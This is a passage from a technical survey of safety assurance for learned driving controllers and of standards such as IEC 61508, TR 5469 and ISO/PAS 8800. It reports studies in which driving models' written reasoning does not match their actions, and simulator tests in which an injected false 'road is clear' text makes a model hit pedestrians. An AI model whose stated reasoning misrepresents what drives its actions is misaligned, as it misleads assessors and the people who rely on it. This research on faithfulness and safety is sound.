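The matrix W₁ computes a value for each candidate, TopK keeps only the k largest values, ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero, and W₂ rebuilds the layer's outputs from the remaining values. Training adjusts both matrices until the rebuilt outputs are close to the originals. Because only a few candidates may be active at once, each tends to represent something that occurs as a unit in the data. People then name a candidate by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

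Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a planner they had trained on 250,000 samples of Waymo's driving data. The planner takes one front camera image, the vehicle's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight), and chooses among several possible trajectories. They grouped features that tended to be active together and obtained four clusters. One matched left turns, one matched right turns, and the other two matched slow and fast driving straight ahead. The clusters identified the route instruction correctly in 98.3% of scenes.

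That number is less impressive than it looks, because the route instruction is one of the planner's inputs. Gagvani and colleagues checked this by combining 9,000 images with different instructions and past motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds or so came from the instruction and the past motion.

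The interventions by Gagvani and colleagues are better evidence. They edited traffic lights and stop signs in the images while keeping the other inputs fixed, and particular features responded consistently. They also raised and lowered single features, and the planner's braking, curvature and sideways movement changed steadily. They report that earlier work had steered robot arms in a similar way. Such experiments show that a feature affects the driving, at least in the scenes tested, but they chose scenes in which the feature was already active.

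Suppose engineers found a feature in version B that grows as the slack h shrinks, and that increasing the feature's activation made the vehicle brake harder. To use this as evidence of conformance, they would have to show that the feature is active in every permitted image with h ≤ 0, and that nothing else in the network ever cancels its effect. The first claim has the same form as the original constraint, and nobody can state it in pixels, so naming the feature does not solve the grounding problem.

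Engineers may be unable to use probes or autoencoders on a model they have bought, because these tools need access to the network's internal values. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that companies building a supplier's large language model into a vehicle have minimal access to its technical details. They also say that attempts to make such models interpretable have generally had limited success.

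### Explanations and justifications

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish two kinds of text that might accompany a network's output. An introspective explanation describes the reasoning the model carried out, while a justification is a learned description of how a person might defend the same output. Justifications are often easier to follow, but Salay and Czarnecki reject them as a basis for safety assurance because they do not reflect what happened inside the model.

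The difference matters most in untested situations. Suppose the earlier controller that brakes for an obstacle's shadow generates the explanation "braking for the stationary vehicle ahead". This explanation fits every test on a sunny day, but an assessor who believes it will wrongly expect the controller to brake on an overcast day too. A correct explanation would have mentioned the shadow, and the assessor would have asked for tests without one. A safety claim always covers untested cases, so its evidence has to describe what produces the behaviour in those cases.

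*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) calls a model mechanistically faithful if its action depends on the scene only through the steps of its written reasoning. If the decision "keep lane" is overwritten with "turn right", the model must turn right, and no other route through the network may restore the original action. Because such interventions are hard to build into training, the paper also defines a weaker check that needs only the finished text and action. The check compares five pairs, such as the scene with its description and the decision with the trajectory, and the text and action pass if every pair is consistent. Every mechanistically faithful model passes, provided the comparisons are correct. But passing does not establish faithfulness, because a model can also pass while computing its action by a route that bypasses the text.

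Clause 8.3 of TR 5469 makes a different distinction, between explainability and transparency. Explainability is a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Transparency means that the people concerned can get appropriate information about the system's internal processes. A system can have one without much of the other. For example, publishing all the weights of version B would make it very transparent but explain almost nothing about its results.

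Clause 8.3 also warns that a system's explanation of its decisions may be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. Developers should therefore ask whether an explanation is correct, complete and reproducible, as well as whether its readers understand it. A model simple enough to explain sometimes makes worse decisions. Even a decision tree, a traditionally readable type of model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can grow too large to understand in real use.

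Clause 9.6 of TR 5469 covers explainable AI as safety evidence. If developers could explain a learned model well enough, they could assure it much as they assure today's safety software, or extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. TR 5469 describes this as impractical for now to demand of every system in its Class II, the AI techniques that need measures beyond the existing standards. Partial methods can still be useful, such as heat maps of the internal units that contributed to a decision. But an explanation extracted from a network's middle layers is not enough by itself to justify safe behaviour, according to TR 5469, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. This limitation applies to the features Gagvani and colleagues found, which come from a single point in their planner.

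### Named quantities and learned vectors at the interface

Developers can reduce the problem by choosing a modular architecture, in which a perception component, often a network, passes a list of objects with their positions and speeds to a separate planner. They can then require the perception component to report the gap to within 1 m of its true value, and a tester can check this against a lidar measurement. There is still a grounding problem in deciding which objects belong on the list, but it is confined to the perception component, and the gap passed to the planner is the same quantity that the requirement refers to.

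The parts of an end-to-end model exchange learned vectors. Many developers add outputs that people can read, such as a map of occupied space around the vehicle or predictions of how other road users will move. Gagvani and colleagues describe these outputs as clues to what a model has understood, but say they give little insight into its inner workings. Their own planner also outputs depth, which they use during training to encourage the network to keep geometric information. Much like a built-in probe, such an output shows that the information is available, but a correct depth map does not guarantee that the braking decision depends on it.

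Vision-language-action models take in camera images, generate text in the form of a description or a chain of reasoning, and produce a trajectory. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model EMMA writes a four-part driving rationale before it produces its waypoints. NVIDIA's developers present the text of their Alpamayo models as a "chain of causation" that links causes in the scene to the driving decision. The developers have reported measurements of how well text and action agree but, according to *VLADriveBench*, have not published the method.

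Models differ in how the reasoning text connects to the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) excluded OmniDrive from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because its planner does not receive the reasoning text, so the text cannot be the reason for the action. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), long texts take too much time to generate while driving, so some developers train models to reason in hidden states. That leaves no text to compare with the action.

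### Whether the text matches the driving

Manalu and colleagues tested four models that take their own written reasoning as an input when planning a trajectory. They kept the images fixed, edited the reasoning and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from each result and expressed the remainder as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

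For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had an average effect of 15.65%, while changing what the text said had an effect of only 3.26%. Both models need some text, but its meaning hardly matters. Meaning did matter for Alpamayo-1.5, where reversing or replacing the decision had an effect of 14% to 19%.

They also compared the direction in the unedited text with the side on which the trajectory ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one data set for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly less often than chance. Some of those mismatches may be harmless, because a vehicle can nudge left within its lane while the road bends right. But the typical endpoints of the "left" and "right" trajectories were only 1 cm apart, and bends in the road would be unlikely to cancel the difference so completely.

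AutoVLA's trajectory thus matches its text well but hardly depends on it, which is possible if both follow from the same images. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found the same pattern in ORION. In the CARLA simulator, ORION's text was compatible with its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. When they inserted a text that had accompanied braking, the planned distance over the next three seconds shrank by 0.44 m on average. Shuffling the words of that text made almost no difference (0.43 m), and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the distance by 0.85 m. An assessor who relied on the high agreement would have wrongly concluded that ORION's text explained its driving.

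Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently in the same tests. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 m less than usual in 5.9 seconds. They also placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a statement that the road was clear. The vehicle always stopped without this statement, but with it, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that blocked the lane.

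There were few trials, and Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, so the simulator's images probably weakened its vision and increased the influence of the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of the effects as upper limits. Their result is compatible with that of Manalu and colleagues, who used real recordings and found that the text mattered, but much less than the cameras. Neither experiment gives firm support for a safety claim, because text with little influence does not explain the action, and text with a lot of influence can cause a collision if it is false.

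Training can bring text and action closer. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in the earlier Alpamayo-R1, which did not receive the later model's additional reinforcement learning. But rewarding good trajectories does not reliably improve the reasoning. Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, had an annotator compare Alpamayo's reasoning before and after such training on 200 samples. The trajectories often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a critic that rewards consistent reasoning. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 18% compared with training on trajectory error alone. That measure uses the weaker check, so the model could still compute its trajectory without using the improved text.

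### Is it necessary to read the network?

This effort might be unnecessary, because the constraint is about when the vehicle brakes. It doesn't matter to a pedestrian whether the network computed the gap, the time to contact or a quantity without a name. If engineers could show that version A commands full braking for every pair of gap and speed with h ≤ 0, they would establish conformance without understanding any of the weights. Governments also license human drivers without examining their brains. By Salay and Czarnecki's count, nearly all the testing methods in ISO 26262 still apply when nobody can read the implementation.

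This argument is right for version A, because a complete demonstration of behaviour makes an explanation redundant, and an explanation that covers only some layers would be worse evidence than the demonstration.

For version B, nobody can list the permitted images or say in pixels which of them require braking. Proofs for camera-based controllers have to start from an assumed model of how a scene produces an image. Engineers can show good behaviour on a finite set of images, but they need some reason to expect the same on the rest. A short driving test is informative for human drivers because examiners already know a great deal about people, including that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. A network that passes the same test might have learned to stop for the colour red, in which case it might not stop for the pedestrian in blue.

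Interpretability could supply some of that missing knowledge, but current methods are better at showing that a controller acts for a bad reason than at confirming that it acts for a good one. One demonstration that a controller brakes for shadows is enough to reject the claim that it recognises obstacles, but engineers can't establish that it will always recognise them by finding more well-behaved features. Finding a bad reason still helps engineers decide what to test. If they discovered that version B's command depends almost entirely on the time to contact, they could work out that it will brake too late at 25 m/s and test it at that speed before drivers use it.

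## How industrial safety standards treat learned components

Before engineers can use either braking controller, an assessor has to accept it under a standard, and the current edition of IEC 61508 contains little guidance for that assessment. The edition's software part, IEC (2010), replaced a text from 1998.

The words "artificial intelligence" do appear in Table A.2 of the software part, which grades techniques for software architecture. Item 5, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", has these grades:

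| SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation for or against | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

This entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults in a running system, such as a program that detects a failing speed sensor and calculates a substitute value. It does not cover a network that decides when to brake, although engineers often read it as a ban on AI in safety functions from SIL 2 upwards. Developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

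This narrower reading doesn't help a learned controller much, because the rest of the software part still applies, including the coding rules and reviews, and a trained network cannot satisfy many of those requirements. The 2024 technical report TR 5469 similarly states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It also notes that the entry on fault correction was under review for future editions of IEC 61508.

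### What the AI does: usage levels

TR 5469 is the closest thing to a common vocabulary in this area. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to conform to it. One of the two axes of its classification scheme is the usage level, which depends on the role of the AI in the safety function. The braking examples here are additions to the definitions in TR 5469.

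| Level | Role of the AI | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A network issues the emergency braking command |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network looks for signs of wear in brake pressure readings |
| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the braking program |
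| B2 | Helps only during development, and no automated decision-making is possible | An AI tool suggests scenes for testing |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned planner drives, with a separately programmed emergency brake behind it |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A network picks the music, in a strictly separated part of the computer |

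A Level C component can affect safety even though the emergency brake works without any AI. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that changes the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. Suppose the emergency brake fails on one demand in 1,000, and the planner needs it only once in ten years. The brake then fails when needed once in 10,000 years on average. If retraining makes the planner follow other vehicles more closely, so that it needs the brake once a year, the average becomes one failure in 1,000 years. That is ten times the earlier rate, with no change to the brake itself.

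Level D requires enough separation to rule out such effects. One way to achieve this is with a hypervisor, a program that keeps other programs on the same computer apart.

### How far existing standards reach: technology classes

The other axis is the AI technology class. An AI technique belongs to Class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if they cannot fully do so but can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs to Class III if nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

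TR 5469 combines the classes and usage levels in a table. For Class I, developers can apply existing standards at every usage level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they need to derive an "appropriate set of requirements" from existing standards and the literature that TR 5469 reviews. The table provides no approach for Class III at those levels. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes because the AI has no influence on safety.

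For a given class, the table has the same kind of entry from A1 to C. A Class II network that issues the braking command and one that only suggests test scenes both need an appropriate set of requirements. The requirements for the braking network should be much stricter, but developers and assessors have to work out for themselves how much stricter.

A footnote limits levels A1 to C to AI that learns only during development, so AI that continues to learn in service can be used only at level D. Elsewhere, the text is slightly less strict and calls for very careful consideration before anyone uses AI that learns in service at the higher levels.

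A single product can also contain elements of different classes. The libraries that run a network are ordinary software and can belong to Class I, while the deep learning model itself is expected to fall into Class II or III under TR 5469. A claim that a system is Class I may therefore be true only of its libraries.

### Annex A and the Class I elements

Annex A shows how the software techniques of IEC 61508 apply to Class I elements. Most entries in its 19 tables list the technique as applicable to AI too. This assessment is much more favorable than Salay and Czarnecki's scores for ISO 26262.

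Much of the difference comes from what each assessment covers. The annex is for elements that already comply with existing standards, so a high rate of applicability is almost guaranteed. Many entries still discuss trained models, though TR 5469 mostly puts these in the other classes. Some are favourable only about the libraries, so counting the favourable entries would give a misleading total.

Some entries in the annex make concrete proposals. For fault detection, the annex suggests checking during operation whether the inputs have moved away from the conditions the developers trained for. For graceful degradation, a system could fall back to a reduced function when the network's certainty drops. The braking vehicle, for example, might slow down when certainty about the scene is low. This helps only if the network's certainty is lower when its output is wrong, which developers would have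 to test. For changes, developers can write a model change protocol in advance, listing the foreseeable triggers for retraining and what to do in each case.

Probabilistic testing also counts as applicable. Developers set a target probability of failure, define the test set for measuring the actual probability, and specify systematically what that set must contain. This differs from the usual pass criterion for software.

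On formal proof, the annex is less optimistic: some level is possible, but hardly for a whole AI application.

The annex's rating of stateless software design as "not appropriate" for AI seems wrong, or at least too broad. A stateless program keeps no memory of earlier inputs. The three-unit braking controller fits this description, as does any other network with fixed weights that computes its output only from the current input.

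The annex also addresses the objection that nobody can specify a pedestrian. It acknowledges the difficulty but cites existing standards for sensors that detect people, such as IEC 61496. These standards break detection down into measurable functions. They require a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance. The requirement is the same whether a program or a network produces the value.

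### Classifying version A

The usage level of version A is A1, since the network issues the braking command itself.

The network's class depends on its weights. TR 5469 treats hand-set parameters as Class I because they reflect engineering knowledge that people can assess. It also allows some learned parameters to be treated as Class I if engineers analyse and verify them after training. Engineers can also extract what a model has learned and use it in further development. In the extreme case, they would recognise the parabola v²/12 in the small controller's three straight lines and write the formula into a program, which would leave no network to classify.

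The three-unit controller is a good candidate for Class I even without that step, because a person can check by hand whether it conforms. This is true with or without the constant 25/24, because the class depends on whether existing methods can determine conformance. Here they show that one version conforms and the other does not.

The answer is less clear for a network with several thousand units. TR 5469 describes the difficult cases as those in which the parameters are too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify. Suppose a solver proves that the large network commands full braking for every permitted pair of gap and speed with h ≤ 0. The engineers have then verified the network without understanding it. One assessor could accept Class I because IEC 61508 has long included formal proof among its techniques. Another could insist on Class II because nobody can review the weights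 or apply a coding standard to them. The first view seems better for version A, since a complete proof makes the missing reviews redundant, but TR 5469 does not settle which class applies.

### The three-stage principle

For AI that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 offers the "three-stage realization principle". The first stage is acquiring data. The second, which includes training, is inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise. The third is processing inputs into outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, divide each property into topics, look for methods that address the topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods.

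An overall argument, such as an assurance case, then has to show that these criteria agree with a general principle of acceptable risk. One such principle is ALARP, under which developers reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which compares a new system with existing ones.

One desirable property in the training stage is specifiability, and one topic under it is the content of the data set. For version B, the developers could require recordings for all 12,000 combinations of 30 speeds, 100 gaps and 4 kinds of weather. They measure the gap with lidar at the same time, so they know the slack h for every recording. In the output stage, one property is verifiability, and the criterion could be that the network commands full braking in at least 9,999 of 10,000 test recordings with h ≤ 0.

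This procedure makes the developers write down what they rely on, so an assessor can challenge each item. The assessor might ask why the developers listed 4 kinds of weather and whether low sun counts as one, or why one failure in 10,000 is acceptable when the failures may all involve white trucks. TR 5469 provides a structure for this discussion but doesn't specify the numbers.

An example in Annex B, a mobile robot that carries material around a warehouse, resembles version B. Cameras feed a neural network that produces a depth image, which gives a distance for every pixel. Ordinary software turns this into a three-dimensional view and triggers a protective stop if something is too close. Only the depth network and its output need special treatment, and developers can validate everything else using existing standards.

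The annex calls for performance measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the whole data set. Pixel measures alone are not enough. An image of 640 × 480 has 307,200 pixels, and a small obstacle may cover 300 of them, so a network that misses the obstacle completely can still classify about 99.9% of the pixels correctly.

The robot's design makes it easier to use test results than it is in version B. If the same kind of network measured the gap for the braking vehicle, and it were always within 1 m of the truth, engineers could change the programmed rule to

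brake fully if measured gap ≤ v²/12 + 1

A measurement error would then never make the vehicle brake too late. At 15 m/s, the rule would use a threshold of 19.75 m instead of 18.75 m. No one could add such a margin to Version B, because it has no measured gap.

### Whether version B is in Class II or III

Version B is also at usage level A1. The examples in TR 5469's annex suggest that it belongs in Class II. The annex puts both the warehouse robot and a camera perception network for a car in that class, on the grounds that developers can identify available methods for all the desired properties.

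However, the annex works through only one property at one stage for each example. For the car, it covers the specification of data and labels, with details such as a third annotator who checks 10% of randomly selected images. For the robot, it covers the verifiability of the outputs. This is enough to illustrate a procedure, as the annex is meant to do, but it omits the decisive step of showing that the methods achieve the necessary risk reduction, which Class II requires. Developers can list methods for any property without showing this.

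The necessary reduction also varies, from a factor of at least 10 at SIL 1 to at least 1,000 at SIL 3. Suppose version B brakes a slow cart in a fenced yard at SIL 1. Tests in that yard might well show that it misses fewer than one in ten demands to brake. On public roads at SIL 3, the same network would need much stronger evidence from a far more varied environment, and perhaps no known combination of methods provides it. So the network could be in Class II in the yard and Class III on the road, even though the name "technology class" suggests a property of the technology alone.

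TR 5469 bases Class III on what was known when the report was published in 2024, so new methods could later move a technique from Class III to Class II. For now, version B on a public road is at best a disputed case of Class II, and a manufacturer who declares it Class II without justifying it has assumed what needs to be proved.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition adopts these classes and calls them "software technology classes". Under IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, the standard applies to Class I algorithms. It applies to Class II algorithms only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs algorithms of any class.

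The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, is confusing on this point. In it, Part 3 "does apply" to software algorithms in two listed items: Class I, and Classes II and III with no condition attached. Taken literally, this would bring Class III under the standard on the same terms as Class I, even though Class III consists of the techniques for which nobody knows adequate methods.

The literal reading is probably a drafting error. Part 3 can only be used with Part 1, so Part 1's condition on Class II should carry over, and Class III algorithms should stay excluded. Listing Classes II and III separately from Class I would also serve little purpose if the same rule applied to all three, so a condition or a "not" may be missing. The drafts contain other drafting errors. Part 1 refers readers to clause 3.2.17 of Part 4 for one of the class definitions, but in IEC's draft of Part 4 that clause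 defines "direct verification", a term for checking the output of software tools.

The final draft was still being approved in 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June and lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1. The summary of Part 1 includes a clarification of the scope with regard to AI among the main changes. The summary of Part 3 no longer mentions AI, although the 2025 draft had an item on it. The wording on Classes II and III is not clear from either summary, so developers should check the scope clauses of the published edition before relying on either reading.

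Even if its wording were perfect, the third edition would not contain a method for assessing version B. The foreword to the 2025 draft of Part 3 limits all requirements on AI to references to external guidance. The same draft has a new annex on "data driven systems", but its headings are about systems that users configure through parameters, for example by entering a stopping distance, which is different from training a network.

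### ISO/IEC TS 22440

Class II therefore depends mainly on TS 22440, a three-part technical specification. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives application examples.

According to the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 of TS 22440 covers using AI within a safety function, using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe, and using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. TR 5469 has almost the same scope but only describes methods, while TS 22440 will require them. Developers are supposed to use TS 22440 together with the functional safety standard for their field, so for Class II they need both.

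DIN lists February 2025 as the start of its project on Part 1. The examples, in Part 3, are further from completion. Voting on that part's committee draft, a fairly early stage, closed on 10 April 2026 according to IEC's record and a day later according to ISO's. If the third edition of IEC 61508 arrives in early 2027, as The 61508 Association expects, it may therefore refer Class II developers to a specification that still lacks its worked examples. That would matter a good deal in practice, because classifying version B depends on judgement that examples could make more uniform.

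### Machinery

Machine builders mostly use two more specific standards. ISO 13849 grades safety functions in performance levels from a to e, while IEC 62061 uses SILs. TR 5469 lists both among the sources developers can use to decide what properties an AI system should have.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the text of IEC 62061 with later amendments, works within the framework of IEC 61508. It covers how to combine parts into a safety-related control system, but not how to design complex programmable subsystems. A builder who wants a camera with a neural network to stop a press when someone reaches in can use IEC 62061 to connect the camera to the press, but not to justify the network. The camera's supplier has to do that, using IEC 61508 and the technology classes.

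In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) lists products that manufacturers may not assess on their own, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, must take part in the assessment. The same applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction published in July 2023.

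It is debatable whether the braking controller would count as self-evolving, because its weights are fixed after training and it changes no more in service than a conventional program does. Read literally, the requirement would cover only components that keep learning after delivery. But TR 5469 restricts learning in service to level D, which rules those components out of safety functions. The literal reading would therefore apply the rule to products that hardly anyone could justify, and would miss the networks that manufacturers want to sell. A broader reading, which counts behaviour that comes from training as self-evolving, fits the rule's purpose better but its wording less well. A manufacturer whose network has fixed weights would be wise to ask a notified body about this early.

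### What a certificate covers

A certificate for an AI product may cover something other than the learned behaviour. TR 5469 describes TensorRT as certified, in contrast to the general-purpose software that developers use for training. TensorRT is NVIDIA's software for converting a trained model into a form that runs efficiently on the target computer. Such a certificate is useful because a faulty conversion could change the commands of a good network, but it covers the conversion and execution of the model, not the choice of weights. Similarly, the note in the draft of IEC 61508 would let a supplier claim a SIL for the hardware that runs a Class III network.

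Even if the three-unit controller with the constant 25/24 ran on certified software and SIL-rated hardware with no arithmetic errors, it would still start braking 1.04 m too late at 10 m/s.

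## How road-vehicle safety standards treat learned components

Version B can hit an obstacle in fog while its camera, computer and software all work as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover such an accident, because it deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation.

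*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a format that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses when an industry needs guidance quickly. Unlike TR 5469, it contains requirements, so a manufacturer can claim to conform to it.

### Three ways to brake too late

Suppose radiation flips the sign bit of the first weight in the three-unit controller without the constant 25/24, changing the weight from 0.83 to −0.83. The calculated braking point is then negative at every speed below 20 m/s, so the vehicle never brakes at those speeds. This is a random hardware failure, which ISO 26262 covers. The usual remedies work as well for a network as for any other data, because error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit regardless of what the number represents.

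Suppose version B cannot detect an obstacle in fog until it is 25 m away. That is enough at 15 m/s, but at 20 m/s the vehicle needs 33 m to stop. No part has failed, so ISO 21448 applies, and the fog is called a triggering condition. Engineers could add a radar or narrow the operational design domain. Solving v²/12 = 25 gives a top speed of 17.3 m/s (62 km/h) in this fog, and a little less after allowing for the time the brakes take to respond.

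Errors in training data are harder to assign to a standard. Suppose the developers of version B measure the gap with lidar and use it to label each training image "brake" or "don't brake", but a timing error pairs every image with the gap from 0.2 s earlier. At 15 m/s, that gap is 3 m too large, so the network learns to brake 3 m too late and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. If the test images have the same timing error, the network passes its tests because its outputs match the wrong labels.

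The timing error is a mistake in development, so the late braking is a systematic failure under ISO 26262. It also fits ISO 21448, because every component works as its developers built it and the function still performs badly. Neither standard offers much help with preventing it, and according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither explicitly mentions deep neural networks. Which of the two applies matters less under ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO says covers undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements.

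### A hazard without an ASIL

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for scenarios in which a triggering condition leads to harm. They can test the scenarios they already know and improve the function, but they have to search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. One accepted principle is a positive risk balance, under which the function must prevent more harm than it adds. The engineers then turn the acceptable risk into validation targets for particular kinds of scenario.

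ISO 26262 starts from a different risk rating. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (how often the situation comes up, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm, C1 to C3). They can add the three numbers to find the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Anything lower is rated QM (quality management).

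A hazard can therefore be QM under ISO 26262 and still need work under ISO 21448. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give an example from the chip maker Qualcomm, where they work. A driver-assistance function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and a learned perception component checks that the vehicle is on one. If the vehicle is on a similar road beside the motorway, the component may mistake that road for the motorway, and the function is then offered to the driver. If the driver accepts, the vehicle may leave its lane and collide with another vehicle.

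They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6, or QM. Their reason is that the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is allowed. ISO 21448, however, requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation. (Their text has "or" instead of "and" in some places, but their risk table uses "and", which makes more sense, because a hazard that injures nobody needs no further work.)

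Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a QM rating does not exempt an AI component from safety analysis, although some in the industry believe it does. This follows from the two rating methods. Their example doesn't establish that hands-off driving is dangerous, because they assume the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit and don't measure it. The QM rating is also sensitive to the controllability rating. A driver whose hands are off the wheel may be slow to take over, and a controllability rating of C3 would raise the total to 7 and the hazard to ASIL A.

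### From causes to requirements

ISO/PAS 8800's causal model of AI errors consists of a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. For the mistimed labels, the chain might run from the timing error through the labels, the weights and the late command to the collision. Engineers can look for a countermeasure at each link, such as synchronising the sensors, checking the labels against a second measurement, testing the network on independently recorded drives or adding a separate emergency brake. The classification by impact matters because braking 3 m early is as large an error as braking 3 m late but rarely hurts anyone.

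Developers use this model to derive safety requirements for the AI system. The hazard analysis itself stays with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so they start from requirements that engineers have already set for the vehicle. For the hands-off function, Abbaspour and colleagues start from the requirement that the vehicle must use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is inside its operational design domain. They then derive more detailed requirements, including these:

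| Starting point | Derived requirement for the perception component |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy drops by less than 1% with position errors of 5 m, camera noise or moderate rain |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between regions and between wet and dry roads |
| Safety analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, the vehicle alerts the driver and starts to slow down within 100 ms |
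| Known insufficiencies | The component checks the calibration of its camera and the drift of its GPS every 10 minutes |
| Measures outside the vehicle | The component fetches current map data every 24 hours |

The figures are only meant to illustrate the method, and some are inconsistent with each other. The component calculates its confidence at least five times a second, which gives at least 180,000 results in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 false classifications in 180,000, while the other half of the same requirement allows only one in ten hours. The developers would have to define "classification" before anyone could test the requirement.

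Abbaspour and colleagues also give an example of an overall target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the vehicle would meet the target only if no more than one in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event. They propose estimating the actual risk in tests and tightening the requirements until the risk is low enough, for example by raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85. However, errors that the network makes with a confidence of 0.95 would still pass the 0.85 threshold.

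ISO/PAS 8800 also has developers define the input space in more detail. For version B, they could divide the operational design domain by weather, light and type of obstacle, and set a requirement for each part. Suppose version B may miss at most 1 in 1,000 obstacles, and 2% of all obstacles appear in fog. If it misses 4% of the obstacles in fog, those misses alone amount to 0.8 per 1,000 obstacles overall. Version B might still meet the overall limit, but a separate requirement for fog would reveal the high miss rate there.

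Every added condition multiplies the number of combinations. The earlier 12,000 combinations of speed, gap and weather become 360,000 if the developers add five kinds of obstacle, three kinds of light and a clean or dirty lens. The refined list still describes scenes in human terms, so it does not solve the grounding problem. It also contains only the conditions that someone thought of, so it might omit, for example, a polished tanker that reflects the empty road behind the vehicle.

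### Data as safety evidence

The longest clause of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a lifecycle for datasets. Developers write requirements for a dataset and design, collect, verify, validate and maintain it. Alongside these steps, they carry out a safety analysis to find flaws in the dataset that could make the vehicle unsafe.

Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each AI safety requirement needs a link to its dataset requirements, and that assessors must be able to follow the link in both directions. If version B has to brake in fog, for example, a dataset requirement might call for 5,000 recordings of obstacles in fog at known distances. An assessor could trace the hazard to these recordings and back. This restores part of the traceability that a network lacks, although the links stop at the dataset and don't extend through training.

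Dataset verification, which compares the data with the dataset requirements, would reveal missing recordings of fog. It would reveal the timing error only if the developers had set a limit on the time difference between camera and lidar. Validation has to consider whether the requirements themselves are adequate, because a dataset can meet all of them and still be unsuitable for training a safe controller.

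This clause answers part of an earlier criticism. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research, standards and regulation, and found that automotive standards paid much less attention to data and the system lifecycle than general AI standards did. The survey appeared in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800, which it lists as a draft. It counted 102 relevant standards in development, so manufacturers must also work out which ones to follow.

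### Testing, safety analysis and operation

Developers first verify the AI system against its own safety requirements, testing the network alone and together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They then validate it as part of the larger system. Suppose version B always commands full braking the moment h reaches zero, as required. It passes verification, but if the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, the vehicle still hits the obstacle. Validation can reveal that the requirement needed a margin.

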